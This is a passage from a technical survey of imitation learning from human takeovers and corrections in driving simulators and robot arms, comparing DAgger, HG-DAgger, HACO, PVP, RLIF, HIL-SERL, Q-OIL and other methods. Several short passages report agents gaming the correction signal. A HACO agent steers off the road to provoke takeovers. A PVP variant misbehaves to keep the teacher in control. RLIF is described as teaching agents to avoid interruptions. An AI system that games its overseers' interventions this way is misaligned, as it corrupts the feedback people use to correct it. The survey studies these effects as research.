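where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the same example the limit is 0.1u. If the teacher can put a mistake right within two steps, u is about 2 and the limit is 0.2. On a mountain road where one wrong turn of the wheel ends in a crash, u can be as high as 100, which brings the limit back to 10. Experience of its own mistakes helps an agent only if the mistakes are ones that a good driver could recover from.

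Both limits use ε, but it stands for error rates in different situations. A wedged glass is probably harder to handle than one on its way to the rack, so ε may well be higher in the second limit.

### DAgger

To lower its error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, the agent needs to know what the teacher would do there. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect those answers. It works in rounds:

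1. The teacher performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The agent attempts the task. At each step the program executes the teacher's action with probability β and the agent's proposed action otherwise.
3. The teacher names the right action for every situation that comes up, whether or not the program executes it.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
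5. The program lowers β and starts another round. After the last round, it keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

Control passes gradually from the teacher to the agent as the probability β falls. If β halves every round, the teacher controls every step in the first round, half in the second, a quarter in the third and about 3% in the sixth. The mathematical guarantee requires only that the average of β over all rounds approaches zero. In the simplest schedule, the teacher controls every step in the first round and none afterwards.

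With that schedule and one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, halving β each round worked slightly better than the abrupt schedule (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that under the abrupt schedule Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, producing thousands of nearly identical examples, while under the halving schedule an occasional action from the teacher freed him. When β fell by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower because the teacher's control kept the agent away from its own mistakes.

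Later theory has made the case for DAgger less clear. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can do much better than εT² suggests if the program trains with *log loss*, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the teacher's action a very low probability. When the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on that. The proof assumes that the agent's policy can match the teacher's exactly.

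Robots that choose from a continuous range of movements are harder to train by imitation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of simple imitators can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. They also found that more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this problem, and that simple policies can too if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Demonstrations are unlikely to do so if the teacher always steers well.

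### Giving answers without steering

DAgger's third step is easy for a planning program but hard for a person, because once β is 0 the agent does not carry out the actions the teacher names, and the teacher never finds out whether they would have worked. The proposed version of SPARC with recorded corrections would work the same way.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared DAgger with ordinary demonstrations. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm clear of three others. The arm could rotate and extend, and a neural network chose its movements from an overhead camera image. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, DAgger-style feedback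 on 40 of the robot's attempts. For the feedback, they watched the attempts on video at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done. Half the students gave the extra demonstrations first, and the other half gave the feedback first.

After 60 attempts in total, policies from teacher-driven data succeeded in about 60% of tests and policies from robot-driven data in about 40%. The researchers suspected that the students' answers were unreliable, so they had five of them operate the robot again and then use the mouse to label the movements they had just made. The correlation between a student's movements and labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two differed even though the situations were familiar, since the robot had followed the student's own path.

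The situations also mattered. The robot's early attempts took it to places from which it would have had to back up or change direction quickly, and policies trained on these attempts made larger errors on new examples of the same kind. This can do lasting damage. In one simulation, an object had to reach a target in a world where its mass was four times greater in one region. A good teacher never entered that region, but the learner did, and its simple policy could not fit the right behaviour both inside and outside it. Teacher-driven training converged to the teacher's performance, while robot-driven training did not.

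When Laskey and colleagues used a programmed teacher that gave correct answers in 100 random grid worlds, robot-driven data was better for simple policies and equally good for flexible ones. This suggests that much of its disadvantage in the human experiment came from the way people had to answer. However, the students in that experiment used different devices for the two methods, and a better labelling tool might have narrowed the gap.

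### HG-DAgger: taking the wheel

Sharing control at random causes a different problem. The driver's steering takes effect on only some of the steps, which feels like a lag and may lead the driver to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide who drives ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The agent drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The person then steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. The program records only the takeovers, adds them to its data after each round and trains a new policy. As in DAgger, the examples start from the agent's own mistakes, but the person choosing the actions can feel the car respond.

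The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. The agent knew its speed, its angle, its position in the lane and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and it chose a speed and a steering angle. HG-DAgger, DAgger and plain imitation each started with a policy trained on 10,000 of the person's actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. DAgger's β started at 0.85 and shrank by 15% per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent was doing more of the driving. The researchers suspect that the lag had begun to spoil the person's steering, though they did not measure this.

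They also tried the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles, so that a collision did no damage.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain imitation | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

Judging by the reported rates, the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. A car that leaves the road once per kilometre on average has a better than one-in-three chance of staying on it for any given kilometre, so one departure against none is weak evidence that HG-DAgger is better than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. The six departures under plain imitation are harder to attribute to chance.

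The takeovers also showed which situations the driver considered dangerous. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the program measured how much they disagreed each time the person took the wheel. It averaged the last quarter of these measurements to set a limit on disagreement. In simulation, cars that started in situations where the networks disagreed less than the limit had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it. A robot-gated system could use such a limit to decide when to ask for help.

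### When to step in

A teacher using HG-DAgger can take full control but has to hold back from doing so too early. Suppose a car drifts towards the edge of the road. If the teacher takes over after 10 cm, the agent gets an example of correcting a 10 cm drift, but not of what to do with two wheels on the grass. If the teacher waits until the wheels are on the grass, the agent gets that example, but the car may end up in the ditch. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise and react to danger quickly.

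Early control is better at preventing waste and harm, but preventing every mistake has drawbacks that depend on the task. Sophie could learn the recipe without ruining any cakes because its kitchen always responds the same way. A real gripper sometimes slips, and a robot trained only on firm grips has no example to follow when that happens.

Disturbing the teacher, instead of waiting for the agent to fail, can soften the trade-off. *DART* (2017) adds random noise to the teacher's actions during a demonstration, so the teacher has to keep correcting small errors, and it adjusts the amount of noise to match the errors of the trained policy. On difficult simulated tasks such as controlling a humanoid body, the noise reduced the teacher's total reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the teacher. In experiments, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection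 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) found that a mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations helps imitators. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), one person operates the robot while a second changes the scene or the instructions.

Another way is to hand over control at a time the teacher does not choose. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) does this with language models on multi-turn programming tasks. These agents are prone to covariate shift because each action depends on everything they have written so far, including their mistakes. A student model starts the task, then an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. The expert's examples therefore start from the student's work, whether it was going well or badly. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes the two models turn by turn,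 much as the original DAgger did. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 27.3% of software tasks, more than published systems built on models twice its size.

Teachers can also withhold help on purpose. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that early help saves a robot from repeating the same failures, while too much help later deprives it of practice. Their system, which combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, regularly sets aside a period when the robot must act without automated help, though a person can still stop it for safety. The period grows after several successful attempts in a row and shrinks after a safety failure, so the robot can make more of its own mistakes as they become less dangerous.

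### Collecting recoveries on purpose

Since 2025, several groups have treated recovery as a skill to teach directly. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. Ordinary takeovers did not supply enough recoveries either. In HG-DAgger-style data from a simulated assembly task, people spent three times as long advancing the task as recovering, and later ten times as long. When a robot misses a shirt collar, a person who takes over tends to insert the hanger from wherever the arm is, which is a difficult movement to copy.

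RaC requires a teacher who takes over to move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the current part of the task. The attempt must end there, because anything that followed would start from a situation the robot had not reached by itself. In simulation, ending the attempt early made better use of the teacher's data than letting it continue.

Backing up is a detour, but it lets the robot try again. If each attempt at the collar succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back up, three independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of success. Backing up also needs less precision than the attempt itself, because the robot can return to any of many acceptable positions, while there is only one way into the collar.

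After five hours of data collection, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of clean demonstrations, but the comparison is rough because the robots and policies differed. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as clean demonstrations and also outperformed HG-DAgger-style takeovers. The comparison with HG-DAgger is more useful for teachers, because both methods let the person take over but differed in what the person did next.

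Hu and colleagues doubt that teachers can stage failures realistically, because a policy's mistakes are specific to that policy. But in *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set up failed positions in four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup, and recorded an operator steering the robot out of them. They also filmed people fixing similar failures with their own hands, which produced about ten times as many examples per hour. Human hands move differently from a gripper, so the robot learned only the timing and size of a correction from the films, and learned the direction and grip from the robot data. They then tested each policy in 80 trials from normal starting positions and 80 from failed ones.

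| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clean robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| the same, plus 300 clean human demonstrations | 45% | 0% |
| 50 clean robot demonstrations and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| the same, plus 300 human recoveries | 80% | 85% |

The zeros are strong evidence of covariate shift, because adding 300 more examples of people doing the task well did not help a robot that was already in trouble. Recovery data also helped when the robot started normally, presumably because robots get into trouble there too, although some of the improvement may come from just having more robot data. Human recoveries could not fully replace robot recoveries, since a robot trained without any robot recoveries succeeded from a failed start only 8.8% of the time. The failed starts in the test were of the same general kinds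 as those in training, so Ge and colleagues have shown that staged failures prepare a robot for similar failures. It remains unclear whether staged failures also cover the mistakes a policy would make by itself, which Hu and colleagues doubt.

Researchers also disagree about how much of each attempt to keep. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a system for folding clothes, follows HG-DAgger and records only the takeovers. For a robot that folds cardboard boxes, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes keeping whole attempts, including the part before the person steps in. In each round, 80% of the training mixture comes from earlier data, 10% from new takeovers and 10% from the rest of the new attempts. Takeovers made up about 30% of the first round's recordings, so this mixture gives them extra weight. The mixture worked better than training on whole attempts or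 on takeovers alone.

Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, and *DeMaVLA* suggests using their frequency to decide whether more teaching is worthwhile. In *Recova* (2026), rounds of DAgger raised a robot's average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one of its tasks, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. An episode without a takeover saves the teacher work but adds no new example of a recovery. *Recova* gives the robot separate recovery skills to use after training, which raised average success to 87.5%. These skills helped most in stacking rings and packing pencils, where one misplaced object blocks every later step.

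## Learning from takeovers in driving simulators and on robot arms

HG-DAgger learns only from the teacher's actions during takeovers. It discards the agent's rejected proposals and every step on which the agent drove. Since 2022, several groups have combined takeovers with reinforcement learning to try to learn more from them. In all their systems the teacher can take over at any moment, but the systems differ in how they use the corrections.

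### One takeover, four lessons

Suppose a simulated car is drifting to the right, and positive numbers mean steering right. On step 1, the policy holds the wheel straight, at 0, and the car comes close to the edge of the road. On step 2, the policy outputs 0.1, which would take the car off the road, so the teacher takes the wheel and steers left, at −0.4. By step 3, the car is back in its lane and the teacher lets go.

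Call the teacher's action h and the agent's proposal p. A program can treat this takeover in at least four ways.

| Approach | Loss or reward | Effect of this takeover |
|---|---|---|
| copy the teacher (HG-DAgger) | loss: −log P(h) | makes −0.4 more likely on step 2 |
| value h above p (PVP) | loss: [Q(s, h) − 1]² + [Q(s, p) + 1]² | moves the value of −0.4 towards 1 and of 0.1 towards −1 |
| penalise what led to it (RLIF) | reward: −1 for the step before the takeover, otherwise 0 | penalises holding the wheel straight on step 1 |
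| store it as experience (HIL-SERL) | reward: the task's own | records that −0.4 earned 0 and led back to the lane |

P(h) is the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. Some systems that copy the teacher use a squared error instead, with the same aim.

The approaches differ most in how they treat step 1, where the trouble began. Copying teaches the agent nothing about this step, because the teacher was not steering then. RLIF penalizes it. PVP unintentionally gives it a high value, because it uses Q-learning without any reward to spread values to earlier steps. With γ = 0.9, the value of holding the wheel straight moves towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. HIL-SERL bases the value of step 1 on what follows. If the best action on step 3 is worth 0.8, the correction is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Step 1 is then worth 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.65 once the policy has learned to make that correction, and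 less until then.

These methods also differ when the teacher overcorrects. If the teacher applies −0.4 when −0.2 would have been enough, copying and PVP push the policy towards −0.4, while RLIF and HIL-SERL leave the agent free to find the smaller correction.

### Simulated driving without a reward

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization) was an early method of the second kind. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, gave their agent no reward from the simulator. On every takeover step, the program minimises

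Q(s, p) − Q(s, h)

which raises the value of the teacher's action relative to the agent's. A form of Q-learning spreads these values to other steps, and the policy looks for actions with high values.

An agent trained this way can learn that being corrected is good. When the researchers removed HACO's safeguard against this, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, where the teacher would take over and supply highly valued actions. Tested alone, it never reached its destination. The safeguard is a cost that the agent tries to keep low, charged on the first step of each takeover:

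cost = 1 − cos(p, h)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction. Each action is a pair of numbers, steering and acceleration. If the agent proposes (0.1, 0.5) and the teacher takes (−0.4, 0.5), the cosine is about 0.64 and the penalty is 0.36. If the agent had proposed (−0.3, 0.5), the penalty would have been only 0.01. The penalty is therefore small when the agent was already correcting itself before a slow teacher stepped in. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the agent learned not to move at all.

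PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) fixes the two values at 1 and −1, so they cannot grow without limit. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* why they did not use rewards of +1 and −1 instead. Q-learning needs to know which state followed an action, and nobody knows what would have followed the rejected proposal. The researchers tried rewarding only the teacher's actions, but the agent misbehaved constantly because this kept the teacher in control and earned it more +1 rewards. PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, because they become rare as the agent improves.

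People supervised both systems in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. The agents then drove alone through 50 scenes not used in training.

| Training method | Steps in total | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,760 | 82% |
| imitation of recorded driving | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 7% |
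| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO, tested by Li and colleagues | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% |
| HACO, tested by Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |

The difference in crashes between learning with and without a teacher is too large to be explained by the set-up. The best takeover methods also needed only roughly a thirtieth of the experience to reach about the same success as the best reward-only learner. HACO's training took about 50 minutes. At that pace, a million steps would take 28 hours.

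HACO's result is less reliable. Its first three runs gave similar results, but success fell from 83% to 14% when largely the same researchers tested it again with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. The 14% figure comes from a single run, as do most of the results for other human-supervised methods. In CARLA, a more realistic simulator, PVP again did best after 24,000 steps (73%), followed by weighted imitation (60%), HG-DAgger (47%) and HACO (40%), each trained for the same number of steps. Learners trained only on reward completed no routes in CARLA after a million steps.

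Much of PVP's success came from spreading the values. Without that step, its success rate in MetaDrive was only 22%. With the simulator's reward added, the success rate was 75.5%, compared with 86% without it, although crashes during training fell to 30.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm done during training. Suppose a bad action slips past the teacher on a share κ of all steps, the teacher drives a share ψ of the time, and a share ε of the teacher's own actions are bad. The expected number of bad actions, with later ones discounted, is then at most

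(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.4. If κ were 0.01, meaning that bad actions slipped past on 1% of steps instead of 0.1%, the limit would be 1.3. How well the teacher protects the car therefore depends on how closely they pay attention, even if they can control every action.

The corrections also affected how the agents drove. Li and colleagues report that HACO's agents were slow and yielded too often at junctions, because people usually brake when they rescue a car, which is right during the rescue but a poor example for the rest of the journey.

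### Blaming the step before

When a safety driver slams on the brakes just in time to prevent a collision, an agent that copies the driver will learn to slam on the brakes. It would be better to learn not to get so close. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it. In its method, Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, the only reward comes from the teacher's decision to step in. The agent trains on all the data, including the takeovers, but is not instructed to copy them.

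Their mathematical argument separates the teacher's skill from the teacher's judgement. Suppose perfect driving is worth 10, the teacher's own driving is worth 6, and the teacher judges the agent by a standard of driving worth 9. Copying leaves the agent up to 10 − 6 = 4 points short of perfect, plus an error term. RLIF replaces the 4 with the smaller of the two gaps, here 10 − 9 = 1. The error term is the same for both:

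δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest shortfall the teacher tolerates before stepping in, and ε is how often the agent's actions differ from the teacher's. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher usually steps in when the shortfall exceeds δ.

The simulated tests used programs as teachers, so the researchers could vary the teacher's skill and timing separately. One program scored about 15 at making a one-legged robot hop, where a good policy scores 100. Agents it trained scored 108 with RLIF and 25 with HG-DAgger. But this program decided when to intervene using a separate estimate of value, which could be much better than its own hopping. When it intervened at random times, the RLIF score fell to 75. On a walking task with a similarly weak teacher, random timing cut the score from 103 to 19.

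A person then taught a real arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in every test. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, its success rate reached 95%. These results show that a person's timing can provide enough information, at least on short tasks where failure is easy to see.

RLIF deliberately trains its agent to change its behaviour to avoid interruptions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This makes sense if the interruptions mark mistakes, but it would teach their warehouse robot to stay indoors because of the rain. The reward also gives an agent no incentive to finish a task unless the teacher intervenes when it is slow, so the agent could end up motionless, like the HACO agent.

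### Takeovers as ordinary experience on real arms

HIL-SERL gives the teacher's action no special meaning at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that records the action, the reward and the next state as if the robot had chosen the action itself. (*Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.) It updates its value estimates by moving them towards

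r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy.

Before training, an operator spends about five minutes collecting images of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises by itself, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail.

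The program keeps one memory for demonstrations and another for what happens during training, and draws half of every batch from each. Takeovers go into both, so the program replays them more often than the robot's own attempts, but it otherwise treats the two the same.

The robots learned twelve tasks, such as plugging a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and the belt took six. Each robot then made 100 attempts alone, and every attempt succeeded. The researchers also trained policies with HG-DAgger, using as many training attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. On the ten tasks where takeovers were practical, these policies succeeded 54% of the time on average. They were also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds across the timed tasks, against 5.4 for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL is faster because it discounts later rewards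 and so favors finishing sooner, while HG-DAgger copies the operator's pace even when it is slow.

Unlike HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL could learn from the success classifier, so comparing the two shows the value of adding a task reward to corrections. A further test on three of the tasks shows how much corrections help when the robot already has the reward.

| Success alone | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
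|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| neither demonstrations nor takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robots needed takeovers to succeed at the dashboard task, where two arms have to align several pins at once. Takeovers did not help with flipping, a fast movement that is hard to correct halfway through. The robots also learned recoveries that nobody had staged for them. For example, when someone forced a gripper open in the middle of a task, the robot picked the object up again and continued.

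The operator still has to use this power with restraint. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers that finish the task make the program overestimate values, especially early on, presumably because the operator's rescues teach it to treat hopeless positions as good ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with HACO, whose success rate fell to 40% when the teacher stepped in rarely and drove for a long time. Both groups recommend short corrections.

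### When people step in, and how well they correct

All these methods rest on assumptions about the person. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these assumptions by having eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated robot arm. Each person taught three manipulation tasks, using a learning program based on HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

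The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates as a yardstick. The only reward comes when the robot finishes, so the value of a state is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps still needed. This value rises as the robot approaches its goal.

Programmed teachers like those in the RLIF study step in when the agent's next action is poor. People did not. The actions that the robot proposed just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other proposals. What set these moments apart was a lack of progress over the preceding steps:

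progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

The researchers turned this into a model that predicts a takeover when progress falls below a threshold. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the model predicts a takeover when the robot has lost progress, not when it has merely paused. On held-out test data, it identified 61% of the moments of human control, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the next action. Only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were correct, compared with 11% for the other model. Loss of progress therefore explains the timing of takeovers better than single bad actions do, but it leaves much of that timing unexplained.

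The corrections were often poor. Each action's score was the number of steps it left to the goal divided by the number the best action would have left, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, against 1.91 for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from success. The person's action was better than the robot's in between 52% and 70% of corrections, so at least 30% of corrections replaced the robot's proposed action with one that was no better.

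People's corrections also differed from what the robots eventually learned to do. A teacher might steer the gripper to the left side of an object when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can work, but a policy that copies both may hesitate between them.

The measure may be somewhat unfair to people. It is a learned estimate and is probably most accurate for the robot's own way of doing the task, so it could underrate an unfamiliar grasp. This matters less for the finding that takeovers were worse than demonstrations, because people supplied both.

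### A bonus that stays where it belongs

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) adds a small bonus b to the reward whenever the teacher chose the action. The bonus draws the agent towards what the teacher tried, and the task's reward decides in the end whether it was a good idea. An ordinary learner would spread the bonus backwards to the steps that got the robot into trouble. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, or value estimators, which learn towards different targets:

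task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Both take the next state's value from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The policy is trained to maximize the optimistic critic's value, with a weak incentive to copy the teacher's actions.

In the drifting car, the correction on step 2 was worth 0.72. With b = 0.1, the optimistic critic values it at 0.82, while step 1 stays at 0.65. With a single critic, step 1 would rise to 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. The leak grows with the length of the takeover. If the teacher drove for ten steps and the policy learned to follow the same path, the bonuses would add

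0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.59

to the value of the mistake that started it, more than half the reward for finishing the task. In a simple grid world with a programmed teacher, an agent with a single critic did get stuck on the way to its goal. On the simulated arm, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

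Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself because takeovers become a smaller share of the agent's experience. It may not fade much in a short training run, though. On one of their real tasks, people had controlled 18% of all steps by the end of training.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. Q-OIL had the highest success and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger made some progress, while HIL-SERL's method and RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. A method can learn slowly and still perform well in the end, so this result is compatible with HIL-SERL's perfect scores on real arms. On three real tasks with one arm and one teacher, Q-OIL had 10 to 50% higher success than the other reinforcement-learning methods and required almost 30% less human effort.

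The two-armed robots started from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers froze it and trained a smaller policy to adjust its actions. The two tasks were to pick up a bottle and push it into the stretchy side pocket of a backpack, and to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The rival method also combined reinforcement learning with copying, and is the same as Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

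| | Rival method | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| backpack: success alone, 30 attempts | 0% | 50% |
| backpack: training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| coffee: success alone, 10 attempts | 30% | 70% |
| coffee: training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain fifteen successes against none, but it could explain seven against three in ten attempts each. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time. Even the backpack result compares only one trained policy with another, and a second training run might have gone differently. The comparison is well designed because only the bonus and its extra critic changed, but it needs repeating with more runs and more teachers.

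### Trusting the teacher less as the agent improves

OHP-RL (Online Human Preference as Guidance in Reinforcement Learning) tries to decide state by state how much a correction should count. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a statement that the person preferred h to p. Their robot learns from a task reward much as HIL-SERL does, and an additional loss pulls its action a towards h and away from p:

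β(s) × ( ‖a − h‖ − ‖a − p‖ )

The double bars measure the distance between two actions. The *gate* β(s) sets the strength of the pull. In states where a person took over, the program trains it towards

β = σ( Q(s, h) − Q(s, a) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Elsewhere, it trains the gate towards zero. If the correction has a value of 0.72 and the policy's current action has a value of 0.2, the gate's target is σ(0.72 − 0.2) ≈ 0.63. Once the policy's action has a value of 0.9, the target drops to σ(0.72 − 0.9) ≈ 0.46.

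Mo and colleagues describe the gate as active only where the person's action is still better than the policy's. But the formula gives 0.5 when the two actions are equally good, and with values between 0 and 1 it can't fall below 0.27. The agent therefore keeps learning from a teacher it has surpassed, though to a lesser degree.

The researchers compared the methods on a real arm with a human operator, then tested the robots alone.

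| Success alone | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI, which learns from a reward and partly copies | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL has a clear lead with the ball, but SILRI did almost as well with the sandbag. Cruder help from the operator lowered SILRI's success rate more than OHP-RL's. In one test, when takeovers only moved the arm away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal, SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%.

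The contribution of the comparison inside the gate is less certain. When Mo and colleagues trained the gate towards a constant 0.5 in takeover states, the robot still pressed the bell every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When they used a weight of 0.5 in every state, it succeeded only 76% of the time. Keeping the teacher's influence close to the takeovers seems to have mattered more for success than working out who was right. These results all come from the easiest of the three tasks.

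### Orders to the robot, advice to the learner

Senft and colleagues expected full control to make training both safer and faster. Takeover experiments suggest treating safety and speed separately. A teacher can have complete control over the robot's next action, while the learning program treats the correction as advice that it may override based on later experience. A robot arm still stops when the person tells it to, even if the person's replacement action turns out to be worse than the original.

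The case for this arrangement is strongest when teachers are imperfect. In a simulated test by Teegavarapu and colleagues, Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest programmed teachers. With perfect teachers, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. The eight people in their study were experienced but still far from perfect.

But an agent can overrule advice only if it has another signal to learn from, which in HIL-SERL, Q-OIL and OHP-RL is a task reward. Imitation needs only the teacher, so it can be used where no reward exists. PVP and RLIF also work without a task reward, but they depend on well-timed takeovers, and PVP needs good corrections as well. The result of imitation is also easy to predict, since the agent is trained to do what the teacher did.

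A wrong reward is more dangerous than a missing one. In the bell task, the robot was rewarded however it rang the bell, but the operator wanted it to press from above, because a push from the side could tip the bell over. Robots that did not learn from the operator's preferences tended to rush in and slide sideways. The reward ignored tipping, so only the operator's corrections could teach the robot to avoid it. A program that weighs those corrections against such a reward can discard what the operator was trying to teach. OHP-RL's gate also has this weakness, since it relies on values learned from the task reward.

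Rewards that a program learns from examples can also be wrong. HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally right on more than 95% of test images, so a robot could still find a position that only looks like success. Wan and colleagues observe that the accuracy of such judgements depends on how well the model handles situations outside its training data, while a person's judgement is closest to the task's intended goal. On this view, strict imitation is safer when a competent teacher cares how the job is done but the reward measures only whether it is finished.

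The available tests do not show that a good reward can be left out without harm. On the bell task, OHP-RL's success rate fell to 34% when Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning and kept only the preferences. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) keeps a reward but uses people's takeovers to adjust it during training. On six real manipulation tasks, this method reduced human effort by 28%, and its robots lost 47.6% less performance than the alternatives when conditions changed after training.

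## The work of supervising every action

Takeover experiments usually measure human effort by the share of steps a person controls. This leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot do well, which can be most of the work.

### Parts of the workload

| Part | What the teacher does | What makes it heavier |
|---|---|---|
| watching | follows the robot closely enough to notice a mistake in time | long sessions, several robots |
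| deciding | judges whether an action is acceptable and what would be better | short deadlines, many alternatives |
| acting | gives a command or steers | long takeovers, awkward controls |
| switching | leaves another task, works out what the robot is doing, then goes back | frequent requests |
| repairing | undoes the effects of their own wrong or missed corrections | a program that learns from every slip |

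Most measures cover only some of these parts or merge them all. The formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker counts only the time spent judging frames, although the *Road Runner* researchers also spent 20 minutes correcting their own labels. The six NASA-TLX scales rate demands such as mental demand and time pressure, rather than activities such as watching or switching, so the kitchen study's lower average for SPARC doesn't show which part of the work became lighter.

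Suppose a robot arm takes 3,000 steps at one per second, and the teacher corrects 2% of them in 12 takeovers of five seconds each. The teacher steers for one minute but has to watch for all 50 minutes, because nobody knows in advance which steps will go wrong.

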